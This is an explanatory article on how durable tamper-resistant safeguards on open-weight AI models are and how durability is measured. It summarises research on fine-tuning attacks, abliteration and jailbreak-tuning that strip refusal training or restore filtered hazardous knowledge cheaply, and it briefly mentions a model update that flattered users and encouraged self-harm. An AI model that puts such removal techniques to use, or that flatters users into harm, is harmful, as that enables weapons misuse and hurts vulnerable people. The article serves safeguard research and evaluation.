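# How durable tamper-resistant safeguards on open-weight AI models must be to be worth having

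## What are tamper-resistant safeguards, and what would count as success?

A tamper-resistant safeguard is a property that developers train into an AI model to keep it from giving dangerous help, such as advice on making a pathogen more harmful. They hope the safeguard will hold when someone with a full copy of the model tries to remove it. Such safeguards matter most for open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Someone who keeps working on the model can get the blocked capability back. How much work that must take for the safeguard to be worth building depends on what the safeguard is for.

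### Weights, training and open release

A language model is essentially a very large collection of numbers, called weights. The weights hold what the model learned in training and determine how it turns a prompt into an answer. Anyone who has the weights and a powerful enough computer can run the model.

Developers set a model's weights in stages. The longest and most expensive is pretraining, in which they adjust the weights so that the model gets better at predicting an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), this is the key stage in which a model's core knowledge forms. The version that developers save at the end of pretraining is the base checkpoint. It continues whatever text a user gives it, and developers have not yet trained it to follow or refuse instructions. They do that afterwards,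 largely through fine-tuning, which is further training on a comparatively small set of examples.

Fine-tuning a model costs far less than developing one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, while small teams can afford fine-tuning and use it to adapt open models to minority languages, legal drafting or medical notes. This is a large part of why people value open weights. Researchers can also study such models directly, and users can keep sensitive data on their own machines. Most of these models are not "open source" in the usual sense, since their developers publish the weights but not the training code or the data. The *Singapore Consensus* estimates that they trail the best closed models by 3 to 12 months, depending on the capability.

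A cheap way to adapt a model is also a cheap way to tamper with it, which means changing its weights or internal workings to weaken a safeguard. A developer teaches a model to refuse by adjusting its weights, and someone else can adjust them again to undo that training. Some tampering needs no further training. In abliteration, for example, someone edits the weights directly to suppress the model's tendency to refuse. Tampering is unnecessary where a developer publishes the base checkpoint alongside the finished model, because a person who wants a version without trained refusals can download the base checkpoint instead. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for testing resistance to tampering, includes base versions among the 21 open-weight models it covers.

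### Refusing and not knowing

Suppose someone asks a model how to grow a dangerous virus. The model may decline although it could answer, or it may have no good answer to give. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, treated these as separate problems and scored them separately. For refusal, they counted how often attempts to extract harmful answers succeeded. For missing knowledge, they counted wrong answers to multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. (The questions test expert knowledge close to the hazardous material, not the hazardous material itself.)

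Refusal is the more flexible safeguard. A developer can train a model to decline almost any kind of request they can describe, and the model keeps its general knowledge for legitimate users. But the dangerous knowledge is still in the weights, so a tamperer has to change only the model's tendency to decline. Very little fine-tuning is needed to undo ordinary refusal training.

Developers can also try to produce a model that lacks the dangerous knowledge. One way is pretraining data filtering, which removes the dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. Another is "unlearning", which tries to remove the knowledge later, though these methods have so far achieved less than the name suggests. The *Singapore Consensus* describes them as suppressing capabilities, and one common explanation for their weakness is that the knowledge remains in the model, where a little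 retraining can bring it back. If the knowledge really is absent, the tamperer must find suitable material and teach it to the model, which should take more data, more computing and more understanding of the subject.

Removing information from a model doesn't guarantee that it will resist tampering, though. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical example in which a model retains no information about the target task but still recovers it in a single training step. Users can also supply missing information without changing the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which a model that knew nothing about biological threats answered questions about them well once the experimenters gave it a text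 containing the answers. Someone who already has the right textbook may therefore only need a model that can read it competently.

Making a model ignorant of dangerous material can also make it less useful to honest users, because a filter coarse enough to catch the dangerous documents will also remove harmless ones. Casper and colleagues read the evidence so far as suggesting that filtering works well when developers remove a whole scientific domain, and poorly when they want to change a simple tendency, such as toxicity or compliance with harmful requests. Offensive hacking is an awkward case for filtering because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers. So developers can't replace refusal with ignorance in every case, and a model may well need both, for different harms.

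### Why outside defences do not bind a private copy

Companies that keep their weights private rely on much more than training. As the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* explains, people reach a closed model only through its developer's interface, so the developer can update, restrict or withdraw the model and see who is using it for what. Because every request passes through the developer, it can also use separate programs to screen prompts and answers, and its staff can check who a customer is and close an account.

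When someone runs a private copy of a model, their requests don't pass through the developer's servers. They can leave any separate filtering software switched off, and the developer can't monitor their conversations because these never leave their computer. If the developer finds a flaw and publishes a corrected version, people can keep using the flawed one.

Recall fails for the same reason, which Casper and colleagues illustrate with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and restored the previous version after outside testers found that the update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not recall gpt-oss-120b in this way, because it is an open-weight model, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. The company could stop offering the file but could not reach the copies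 on other people's machines.

The *International AI Safety Report* calls removing a model from the big hosting sites a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, who may not know where else to look, though motivated people can find a copy that someone has saved or posted elsewhere. Once someone has a copy, the only safeguards the developer can still count on are those in the weights.

### Resistance as a matter of degree

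Casper and colleagues assume that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, including tamper-resistant ones, so the practical aim is to make harmful fine-tuning "sufficiently onerous". What counts as success therefore depends on how onerous is enough. They think it is still unclear whether developers can make models resistant enough to create a meaningful barrier to misuse.

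The durability of a safeguard is how much effort it withstands before the blocked capability returns. Recovery cost is everything an attacker needs to get that capability back in a given model, including data, skill, time and computing. The attack budget is the most that a given kind of attacker can or will spend. A safeguard holds only against attackers whose budget is below the recovery cost, so the same safeguard can stop a bored teenager but not a funded laboratory.

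The developer influences only one side of that comparison. *A Few Steps Further* (2026), a study of why defences against malicious fine-tuning erode, notes that the attacker alone decides how long to keep training. It repeats advice from older research on attacks against machine-learning systems to be suspicious of any defence that holds for 100 rounds of attack but has not been tested against 1,000, because few realistic attackers could run 100 rounds but not 1,000. A developer who reports that a safeguard survived a fixed amount of fine-tuning has therefore described its resistance only at that amount, and readers still need to know which attackers would stop there.

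The scale has a natural upper end because Tamirisa and colleagues assume that no attacker will spend a significant fraction of what pretraining cost, since that money could instead train a model with no safeguards. A safeguard also counts as a success only if the model remains useful for everything it was supposed to do. They therefore rule out overwriting the weights with random noise, which would stop anyone from recovering dangerous capabilities but would destroy the useful ones too.

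### Five standards short of impossibility

The meaning of "sufficiently onerous" depends on the goal, and people who argue about tamper resistance often have different goals in mind. A result that satisfies one goal can be irrelevant to another. At least five are worth distinguishing.

**Stopping low-skill actors.** This standard concerns people who would misuse a model if it answered them but who can't or won't alter it. The *International AI Safety Report* expects that many users lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards. A safeguard fails this standard if such a person gets the blocked help anyway, which can happen when one skilled person posts an altered copy for everyone to use. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

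**Buying time.** Here the safeguard is meant to hold back capable attackers too, but only for a while. The protection period is the time for which the recovery cost stays above a given attack budget, and its value depends on what others do during it. Companies that make DNA to order, for instance, could start screening orders for dangerous sequences. The safeguard has failed if the recovery cost falls within the attack budget before those defences are ready. A long delay that nobody uses is also a failure, even though the safeguard itself worked.

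Another standard is **making recovery harder than the alternatives**. It applies to attackers who will get comparable help from whichever source takes the least money and effort, such as another open model, a closed model tricked into answering, or a human expert. The safeguard fails if breaking it is still the easiest option. Once it isn't, further durability changes little, because the attacker has already gone elsewhere. This standard is closely related to marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people can already do with existing models and other means. Its drawback is that a weak safeguard passes easily when there are many easy alternatives, even though it does almost no good in that case.

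A safeguard that can be removed in an hour might still leave evidence of tampering. Tamper evidence means that someone can detect an alteration afterwards, and attribution means tracing an altered model or its output to the source model or to the person who altered it. Hosting sites and investigators can use both against people who distribute or openly use altered models. Both fail if the evidence is as easy to destroy as the safeguard, or if the altered copy stays on a private machine. Developers can already build identifying behaviours into a model or identifying patterns into its weights, but the *International AI Safety Report* lists making these survive modification as an open problem.

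**Drawing a legal and moral line.** This goal concerns people and organisations with something to lose, such as companies, hosting sites and professional researchers. Removing the safeguard must be a deliberate act that a court or an employer can recognise as one, but it need not be difficult. The safeguard fails if it comes off by accident, and Casper and colleagues note that even benign fine-tuning can bring out harmful behaviour in a model that was relatively safe before. The law may also hold developers responsible. Tamirisa and colleagues point out that tort law, the law of civil wrongs, obliges developers to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, and suggest that a developer could become liable if its model is easy to turn to critical harm.

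A cheap padlock on a garden shed can meet some of these standards and fail others. It keeps out a child who would have wandered in through an open door. It delays a thief with bolt cutters by perhaps a minute, which helps only if somebody is already on the way. If the shed next door is open and holds the same lawnmower, the thief will go there instead, so the lock protects its owner without reducing theft in the street. A cut shackle is evidence of a break-in but doesn't identify the person who cut it, though that person would struggle to claim he thought he was allowed in.

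Open-weight models are at a disadvantage compared with padlocked sheds because a model's safeguard only has to be removed once. A thief has to cut a new padlock at each shed, but someone who strips the safeguard from a model can copy the modified file for free and give it to people who couldn't have removed the safeguard themselves.

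## How is durability measured?

The most useful measure of a safeguard's durability is the fewest resources an attacker needs to remove it. Researchers usually report the number of fine-tuning steps a model withstood before the blocked capability came back, which is easier to count. Others report how much text the attacker trained on, or how much computing or effort the attack took. Casper and colleagues list this mixture of measures among the reasons why results from different studies are hard to compare.

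### Steps, tokens, operations, dollars and hours

In one fine-tuning step, the training software takes a batch of examples and adjusts the model's weights slightly to help it predict them. The attacker chooses the batch size, so the number of examples per step varies between attacks. Tamirisa and colleagues tested their safeguard with attacks that included 1,000 steps of 64 examples each. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used about 10,000 steps of 16 examples each to attack models pretrained on filtered data. That is about ten times as many steps but only two and a half times as many examples.

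Measuring durability in different units can distort comparisons between studies. Casper and colleagues observe that teams who build defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples, while outside testers find that the best defences last only several hundred steps. *TamperBench* repeats the comparison but gives both figures in steps. At 32 examples per step, 300 steps is 9,600 examples, so part of the apparent gap may come from the change of unit.

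Step counts can also differ between two versions of a model that behave identically. A developer can rewrite a model by changing many of its weights in ways that cancel out, just as 6 × 4 and 3 × 8 both make 24, so that it answers every prompt exactly as before. But fine-tuning adjusts the individual weights, so the rewritten model may learn faster or slower. Rosati and colleagues removed an ability from a small model and found, in a single comparison, that rewriting the model cut recovery from 280 steps to 25. They then tried rewriting on two of O'Brien and colleagues' models, one with filtered training data and one without, in three runs of 293 steps each. The filtered model reached 58.5% accuracy on the fine-tuning material, compared with 68.9% for the unfiltered one. After rewriting, the filtered model reached 69.3%. A different rewriting slowed the unfiltered model, which typically needed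 225 steps to reach 60% instead of 125.

These runs were far shorter than 10,000 steps, so they don't establish how long filtering holds up. But they mean that a developer could report a better step count without removing any more knowledge from the model, and that an attacker could reverse the change with little compute.

Counting tokens, the word fragments in which a language model reads text, avoids the problem of batch size but doesn't distinguish expert material from filler. It also counts repeated text each time the model reads it. O'Brien and colleagues' attack used 305 million tokens, but this was two passes through one collection of 24,453 documents, so an attacker would have needed to find only half that much text.

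Measuring an attack in computing operations (individual additions and multiplications) accounts for the model's size. Fine-tuning a model with 70 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights) takes about ten times as many operations per token as fine-tuning one with 7 billion. Counting operations also makes it easy to compare an attack with pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues pretrained each model on 550 billion tokens, so their attack took roughly 1/1,800 as many operations as pretraining. An operation count doesn't show how efficiently the attacker used the chips or how many earlier attempts failed.

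Stating the recovery cost in dollars makes it easy to compare with an attack budget, but the figure holds for only one date and one kind of buyer. Computing gets cheaper, and someone with access to a university's machines may pay nothing.

Measuring durability in hours of expert work would account for the attacker's skill, which none of the other units does. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, point to the rating of safes as a precedent. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes, so it specifies the attacker's skill, tools and time. A claim that a safeguard resists 10,000 training steps specifies only the time, and the attacker can change how much training each step does. A figure in expert hours, however, goes out of date as soon as somebody publishes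 working attack code.

### Recovery time and the fastest attack

Rosati and colleagues give a formal definition in which durability always depends on a stated set of attacks. Let $\theta$ be the released weights and $A$ an attack protocol, meaning a set of rules for which weights the attacker trains, how large the adjustments are and how the software picks its examples. After $t$ updates the weights are $\theta_t$. The loss $L(\theta_t)$ measures how badly the model predicts the attack data, so it falls as the model learns. Recovery time is the first step at which the expected loss is at or below a chosen threshold $\epsilon$:

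$$\tau^{\epsilon}(\theta; A) = \min\{\,t : \mathbb{E}[L(\theta_t)] \le \epsilon\,\}$$

If the loss never gets that low, the recovery time is infinite. The $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over the chance elements of the attack, such as the order in which the examples happen to come. Robust durability is then the smallest recovery time over the whole family $\mathfrak{A}$ of allowed attacks:

$$\tau^{\epsilon}_{\mathfrak{A}}(\theta) = \inf_{A \in \mathfrak{A}} \tau^{\epsilon}(\theta; A)$$

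(For practical purposes "inf" means the minimum.)

Suppose an evaluator tries three attacks on a model and they succeed after 9,000, 4,000 and 150 steps. Against a real attacker, the model's durability is 150 steps, because the attacker can copy the model and try all three methods, or read the evaluator's paper and start with the fastest. The average, about 4,400 steps, would apply only to an attacker who picks a method at random and sticks with it, though it is a better guide to accidents. Qi and colleagues separate the worst-case problem, in which the developer wants to stop every adversary, from the average-case problem, in which an ordinary user fine-tunes a model for an innocent purpose and accidentally damages its safeguards.

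Because robust durability is the minimum across all possible attacks, one successful attack proves that it is no higher than the effort that attack took. A failed attack rules out only itself, since there may be a faster one that nobody has tried. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge this about their own tests and think other attacks could likely get more out of their models. "Resists 10,000 steps" therefore means that the attacks they tried had not restored the capability by then.

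Recovery time can also understate the effort needed to restore a capability, for two reasons. Rosati and colleagues count updates only from the start of training, which leaves out preparation. A low loss on the attack data may also partly reflect memorisation. In their own experiment, the rewritten filtered model scored 69.3% on its training material but only 54.0% on questions kept back from training.

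### What 10,000 steps cost

O'Brien and colleagues' attack is a useful case to convert into money because they published most of the necessary figures. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token: two to run the model and four to work out the adjustments. For 6.9 billion parameters and roughly 300 million tokens, this gives

$$6 \times (6.9 \times 10^{9}) \times (3 \times 10^{8}) \approx 1.2 \times 10^{19} \text{ operations.}$$

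They used Nvidia H200 chips, each of which can perform at most about $10^{15}$ operations a second in the number format usual for training. Training runs fall well short of that maximum. At an average of 40%, one chip would take about 8.6 hours to run the attack. Rental prices vary a lot between providers, but at an assumed $3 an hour the attack would cost about $26.

O'Brien and colleagues report that the attacks took about 17 hours on two chips, or 34 chip-hours. They carried out four runs but don't make clear whether the 17 hours covered one or all of them. If it covered one, the chips were working at only about 10% of their maximum speed. If it covered all four, each run took 8.5 chip-hours, which is almost exactly the rule-of-thumb estimate.

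| Assumption about one run | Chip-hours | Cost at $3 an hour | Cost at $6 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip averages 40% of maximum speed | 8.6 | $26 | $52 |
| 17 hours on two chips | 34 | $102 | $204 |

Casper and colleagues write that attacks of thousands of steps "may only take minutes and cost tens of dollars", which fits the upper row. To finish in minutes, an attacker would have to rent many chips at once. If the work divided perfectly, 32 chips would take about a quarter of an hour for the same total price. Other estimates put the 10,000-step attack at around $200, which matches a slow run at a high rental price. The estimates differ by a factor of about eight because of chip efficiency and price. More importantly, a hobbyist could afford the attack at any of these prices.

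### What the computing bill leaves out

O'Brien and colleagues doubt that requiring extra steps does much to hinder attackers. They argue that an attacker who can run 100 steps almost certainly has the computing power, code and expertise to run thousands more with very few additional resources. If so, attackers need most of the resources for breaking a safeguard before they run the first step, and doubling the number of steps it withstands comes nowhere near doubling the resources they need.

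O'Brien and colleagues think data, rather than computing, could be the bottleneck for attackers. Their attack used documents from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a research collection of texts and multiple-choice questions on subjects close to weapons development. Its makers reported spending more than $200,000 on it. O'Brien and colleagues infer that good fine-tuning data might cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require much expert time, and that truly dangerous material could be even harder to assemble. On those figures, the data would cost at least a hundred times as much as the computing.

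That estimate is loose. The $200,000 also paid for test questions, which an attacker could do without, and O'Brien and colleagues say that nobody yet understands how the effort put into a dataset relates to how well fine-tuning on it works. The data may also cost very little if the knowledge is still somewhere in the model. Qi and colleagues took a model that Tamirisa and colleagues had treated to forget hazardous biology, and largely restored its score by fine-tuning it on biology text that the treatment was supposed to leave alone.

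Failed attempts add to the cost. At $102 a run, five attempts cost about $500, and a search through 40 settings costs about $4,000. A sensible attacker would rule out bad settings with shorter runs, which is cheaper but takes more judgement, because someone has to notice that a run has gone wrong and guess why.

Finally, the attacker has to check the result. A trained biologist can ask the altered model questions they already know the answers to, but a novice may be unable to tell recovered expertise from fluent nonsense. Novices are the people a safeguard has the best chance of stopping, and checking the result could be the hardest part of the attack for them, but a step count doesn't include it.

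### From a test score to dangerous help

Every unit measures the effort needed before the capability "returns", which evaluators judge by a test score. For biology, the score is usually accuracy on the WMDP questions. Each question has four answers, so random guessing scores 25%. But O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so a model could climb from 25% to 46% during an attack without learning any biology.

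A model can sometimes answer a multiple-choice question correctly without knowing the subject. To reduce this problem, researchers in one study dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a second format, in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. One kind of attack, which interferes with the model's internal activity as it reads the question, raised scores in the multiple-choice format but not in the second. The researchers suspect that the attacked model had picked up general rules for answering multiple-choice questions.

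The test questions cover facts, but helping someone build a weapon takes more than knowing the answers. O'Brien and colleagues note that real biological risk may depend on other abilities, such as interpreting images and using software tools. If tampering restores a model's score, an evaluator who assumes it has also restored the dangerous capability may therefore understate the safeguard's durability. An evaluator may also overstate durability, because a model can do badly on the test and still have the knowledge.

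### How small changes reversed published results

Qi and colleagues found an example of that opposite mistake when they re-tested two published safeguards. One was Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR), by Tamirisa and colleagues. The other was RepNoise, an earlier method that Domenic Rosati also worked on, which scrambles a model's internal handling of harmful requests. Qi and colleagues tested the models that the original teams had released, using only the kinds of attack that those teams claimed their safeguards could withstand.

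The RepNoise team's code had presented the training examples in the same order every time. Qi and colleagues shuffled them and ran each attack five times. At two of the original settings, the most successful of the five runs left the protected model almost as harmful as an unprotected one. The TAR model started at 25% on the biology questions. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of three attacks failed completely and the third raised the score to about 45%. Over five runs, the highest score for each of the three attacks was above 60%, close to the model's score before any treatment.

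The published figures all lay within the range that Qi and colleagues observed, so the original teams had not misreported anything, but they had run an unpredictable attack only once. Repeating an attack is one of the easiest things an attacker can do. Because the formal definition of recovery time averages over chance, an evaluator would have to treat "run it five times and keep the best" as a separate attack that uses five times as much computation.

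Other small changes also made the attacks more reliable. Qi and colleagues replaced the teams' own training code with a widely used standard program, and they started training more gently. The gentler start helped the attacks because the TAR model's resistance came partly from a severe disruption in the first few steps.

The TAR model's score could also be raised without any fine-tuning. The first released version scored 25% under the standard test format, but above 45% when the same questions were put in the chat format for which the underlying model was built and people or another AI model read its full answers. Tamirisa and colleagues meanwhile released a second version without this flaw, but it often gave garbled replies to innocent questions such as "What is microbiology?".

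The original evaluation had also missed much of the damage to the model's usefulness. On GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems, the untreated model scored 74.4%, while the two TAR versions scored 1.5% and 4.8%.

Qi and colleagues examined only two safeguards, and they acknowledge that these may still hinder some attackers. A test's result can also mislead because of when the evaluator stops the attack, even if everything else is done right. *A Few Steps Further* tested six defences on four models at three training speeds. Each run used the same attack, making three passes through 9,000 harmful examples, and the researchers measured harmfulness and general ability at 21 points along the way. In all 72 runs the model ended up more harmful than at release, by an average of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1, though some models also lost general ability. Plotting results over the course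 of an attack is much more useful than reporting a single figure, because readers can look up the result for the attack budget they care about.

### TamperBench

*TamperBench* tries to standardise the search for the worst case. It tests each of 21 models against nine attacks. Two fine-tune the model on harmless data to imitate accidental damage, and the other seven represent deliberate tampering. For each pairing of model and attack, software tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most harmful result.

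They scored harmfulness with StrongREJECT, which rates answers to forbidden requests from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing they are. A convincing answer can still be wrong, so this score is also a proxy. A result counted only if the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, fell by no more than 10% of its original value. Without that condition, the search can favor models that have lost much of their general ability. For one version of Qwen3-8B, the most harmful result the search found came with a drop in MMLU-Pro accuracy from 59% to 18%.

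Even with the condition in place, each of the 21 models had at least one attack that raised its harmfulness above 0.74. Among undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the worst-case scores were between 0.86 and 0.90. The most damaging attack for 14 of the 21 models was a form of "jailbreak-tuning", which trains a model to respond to a manipulative style of prompt. Plain fine-tuning on harmful examples was nearly as effective, averaging 0.82 against 0.84.

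Ordinary safety training made no consistent difference. The finished Qwen3 models generally ended up less harmful after tampering than their base checkpoints, while the finished Llama 3 models tended to end up more harmful than theirs. Five of the 21 models were versions of a Llama model with added defences. Of these, TAR lowered the worst-case score the most, by 0.12, but even before any attack it got only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, against about 45% for the undefended model. Some of that drop occurred because it failed to give answers in the requested format.

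The benchmark covers only safeguards based on refusal, so its results don't carry over to models that lack the dangerous knowledge. Most of the models tested were small, although two larger ones, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, were about as easy to tamper with in early tests. The headline score measures how much harm an attacker can achieve but ignores the effort required, so a model whose safeguards failed on the first of 40 trials can get the same worst-case score as one whose safeguards failed only on the last.

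One of its side experiments varies the attacker's effort. The researchers tuned a defence called Booster against a weak attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. On Qwen3-8B, this lowered the harmfulness score after the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full-strength attack, every defended model in the experiment scored at least 0.82.

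## How durable are the safeguards that exist?

Ordinary refusal training fails after a handful of fine-tuning steps. The best defences added after pretraining last several hundred steps when outsiders test them. Models trained on filtered pretraining data have reportedly resisted 10,000 steps, but that figure comes from the team that built the filter, and a second team has since questioned how much of the resistance is due to the filtering.

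### Refusal training and unlearning

Many open-weight models use safeguards that developers designed for closed models, chiefly refusal training. Refusal training gives substantial protection against manipulative prompts, but Tamirisa and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which it broke down after a few fine-tuning steps. In their own tests, they fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with ordinary refusal training, in five ways. They then gave it a standard set of prompts that try to trick a model into harmful answers, and on average 72.5% succeeded.

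Jain and colleagues (2023), whom O'Brien and colleagues quote, offer one explanation. They say that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's existing abilities, which makes them seem to be gone, but rarely changes the abilities themselves.

The same explanation fits most unlearning. When Tamirisa and colleagues used an unlearning method called RMU to remove biosecurity knowledge from the Llama model, its score on the WMDP biology questions fell from 70.5% to 31.2%, not far above guessing. Fine-tuning attacks brought the average score back up to 64.9%. Casper and colleagues report that the leading fine-tuning and unlearning methods have consistently been undone within dozens of training steps.

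### Training against simulated attacks

TAR, the method that Tamirisa and colleagues published in 2024, was an attempt to do better by rehearsing the attack in advance. The developer first applies an ordinary safeguard, which doesn't itself need to resist tampering. The second stage then repeats the following cycle:

1. The software picks a simulated attack and runs it on the model for 64 fine-tuning steps.
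2. It measures how much of the blocked capability the attacked version has regained.
3. It goes back to the version from before the attack and adjusts those weights so that the same attack would achieve less.
4. It also adjusts them to keep the model's performance on harmless text close to what it was.

For the weapons-related subjects, Tamirisa and colleagues ran 750 of these cycles. In symbols, the training looks for weights $\theta$ that minimise

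$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

The first term is the average, over the simulated attacks, of a loss that is high when the attacked model has recovered. The second is high when the model has become worse at harmless tasks. The two $\lambda$s set how much each term counts, and for biosecurity the first counted four times as much as the second. It may not be feasible to calculate exactly how each of the model's weights affects the result of a 64-step attack, so the software approximates this by treating the attack's changes as a fixed amount added to the original weights.

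The choice of $L_{\text{TR}}$ mattered a great deal. Earlier researchers had tried to make the attacker's training loss as high as possible. When Tamirisa and colleagues did this, the model learned to make the loss shoot up for only the first few steps of a simulated attack. The loss then fell again and the attack succeeded. They got better results by training the attacked model to be as uncertain as possible about the next word, which eventually impeded the simulated attack throughout. The early-steps problem may not have gone away completely, since a gentler start helped Qi and colleagues' attacks so much.

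Tamirisa and colleagues tested the biosecurity version against 26 attacks and the chemical security and cybersecurity versions against 24 each. Most attacks ran for 500 steps, about eight times as long as the simulated ones. The general-knowledge scores in the table come from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, and exclude the subjects related to each safeguard.

| Subject | WMDP score, no safeguard | WMDP score with TAR | Average WMDP score after attacks on TAR | General knowledge without and with TAR |
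|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3%, 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2%, 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2%, 60.7% |

These results were much better than any earlier method had achieved in the same tests, but they are averages, so they don't show how TAR performed against the most effective attacks. Red-teaming results for individual attacks show that TAR's resistance varied when the attacker used parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small number of additional ones. It also varied when the attacker made larger or smaller adjustments per step than the simulated attacks had made. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning is a common way to save memory when adapting a model, so an attacker who used it would not be using an unusual method.

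Tamirisa and colleagues say the method is sensitive to which attacks are used in training, and they show that a developer can patch particular weaknesses by adding the relevant attacks. Casper and colleagues suggest that a more varied set of simulated attacks might produce more general resistance. But the developer has to choose the attacks before release, and an attacker can then use one that wasn't included. In the re-test described in the last section, Qi and colleagues broke the safeguard without a new kind of attack.

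TAR was less effective at preserving refusal. After five fine-tuning attacks, manipulative prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. TAR also lowered the model's score from 8.1 to 6.3 on MT-Bench, a test in which another AI model rates conversation quality out of 10. A safeguard that fails nearly two times in three does little to stop someone who can ask again.

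### Several hundred steps under outside testing

The pattern with TAR is typical of defences that developers add after pretraining. Casper and colleagues' figure of several hundred steps under outside testing applies even to methods designed to resist tampering. Methods that last longer tend to do major damage to the model's general knowledge and fluency.

The best single estimate is probably that safeguards added after pretraining withstand several hundred steps of fine-tuning, though this is a judgement about the literature rather than the result of one controlled comparison. It is also weak evidence about the safeguards in the models people download. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported fine-tuning attacks on it before release. OpenAI described those attacks as extensive but, according to O'Brien and colleagues,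 didn't say how many steps or examples they used.

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that safeguards designed to resist fine-tuning remained brittle when someone manipulated a model's prompts or internal activity without training the model further.

### Filtering the pretraining data

If fine-tuning leaves a model's underlying capabilities largely intact, developers who want a durable safeguard have to build it in during pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues tested this approach by removing much of the material on dangerous biology from the training data, then training models from scratch.

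O'Brien and colleagues' filter has two parts. The first is a list of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model extracted from scientific papers on subjects close to biological weapons. Software searches every document for these terms and flags any that contains at least two. This takes little compute because it only involves matching text, and it cleared 91.6% of the pretraining documents without further checks. The second part is a small language model that reads the flagged documents and estimates whether each is really about the unwanted subject. They trained it on about 198,000 labelled documents.

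The research focused on two versions of the filter. The strong filter uses only the list and removes everything it flags, which came to 8.4% of the pretraining documents, or roughly 35 million web pages. The weak filter does the same for most of pretraining but checks flagged documents a second time in the final phase, when the model trains on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text. It removed about 5% of the documents in that phase, compared with 9.4% for the strong filter.

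Filtering added very little computation. The most demanding version, which used both parts of the filter throughout, took 0.83% as many operations as training the model. More than half of those operations went on generating extra training examples for the small language model. The main practical drawback is that filtering has to happen before pretraining, so a developer can't apply it to a finished model. As Casper and colleagues point out, a mistake may only become apparent at the end of a long training run, which the developer might then have to repeat.

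All the models had 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on the same amount of text, because O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered ones on the text left after filtering for slightly more than one pass. Before any attack, the strong filter reduced the score from 43.0% to 35.4% on the multiple-choice biology questions that models couldn't answer from the options alone. When the models rated each answer separately, the filter reduced the score from 36.3% to 24.4%, about the level of random guessing.

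They then attacked the filtered models with the 10,000-step fine-tuning run whose cost the last section estimated. Two runs trained all the weights and two were parameter-efficient. They report that the filtered models resisted all four, and were more than ten times as resistant as models with defences added after pretraining. This test was unusually long. Their table of ten earlier studies that tried to recover dangerous biology knowledge by fine-tuning lists a maximum of 3,000 steps, and four of the ten stopped at 20 or fewer.

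The "more than ten times" figure calls for some caution because O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering directly with circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal processing of harmful material, but not with TAR, which they considered computationally expensive and delicate. All four attack runs also made adjustments of the same basic size, and the published curves show the average and spread of the runs instead of the most successful one, so a better-tuned attack might have worked sooner.

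Fine-tuning the models on ordinary Wikipedia text for the same length of time didn't change the filtered models' biology scores, but it quickly disabled circuit breaking. A company that adapts a filtered model for an innocent purpose is therefore unlikely to restore the dangerous knowledge by accident, at least if its data has nothing to do with biology.

### What filtering costs the user

O'Brien and colleagues found almost no loss outside biology. Across four general tests of knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension, the unfiltered model averaged 56.1%, the model with the strong filter 55.5%, and the model with the weak filter 57.9%. TAR's loss of 7 to 13 points looks severe by comparison.

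But general tests are unlikely to reveal the losses one would expect from this filter. The published sample of its list includes "bioinformatics", "microcephaly" and the name of a mosquito species, along with many terms from cancer research and immunology. When O'Brien and colleagues checked the list on a mixed set of labelled documents, it caught 98% of the documents it was meant to catch, but more than half of those it flagged were harmless. Someone who wants help with a vaccine study or a medical degree might therefore notice a gap that a test of common sense would miss. O'Brien and colleagues warn that removing so much text may affect models in ways standard tests don't cover, though they expect better filters to reduce the problem.

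They also tried to strengthen the safeguard by teaching the model false biology. They had another AI model rewrite the scientific papers to include errors, then mixed the results into the final phase of training. This slowed fine-tuning attacks slightly at most, and it often raised the model's biology score, perhaps because the false documents taught the model to recognise the style of a right answer.

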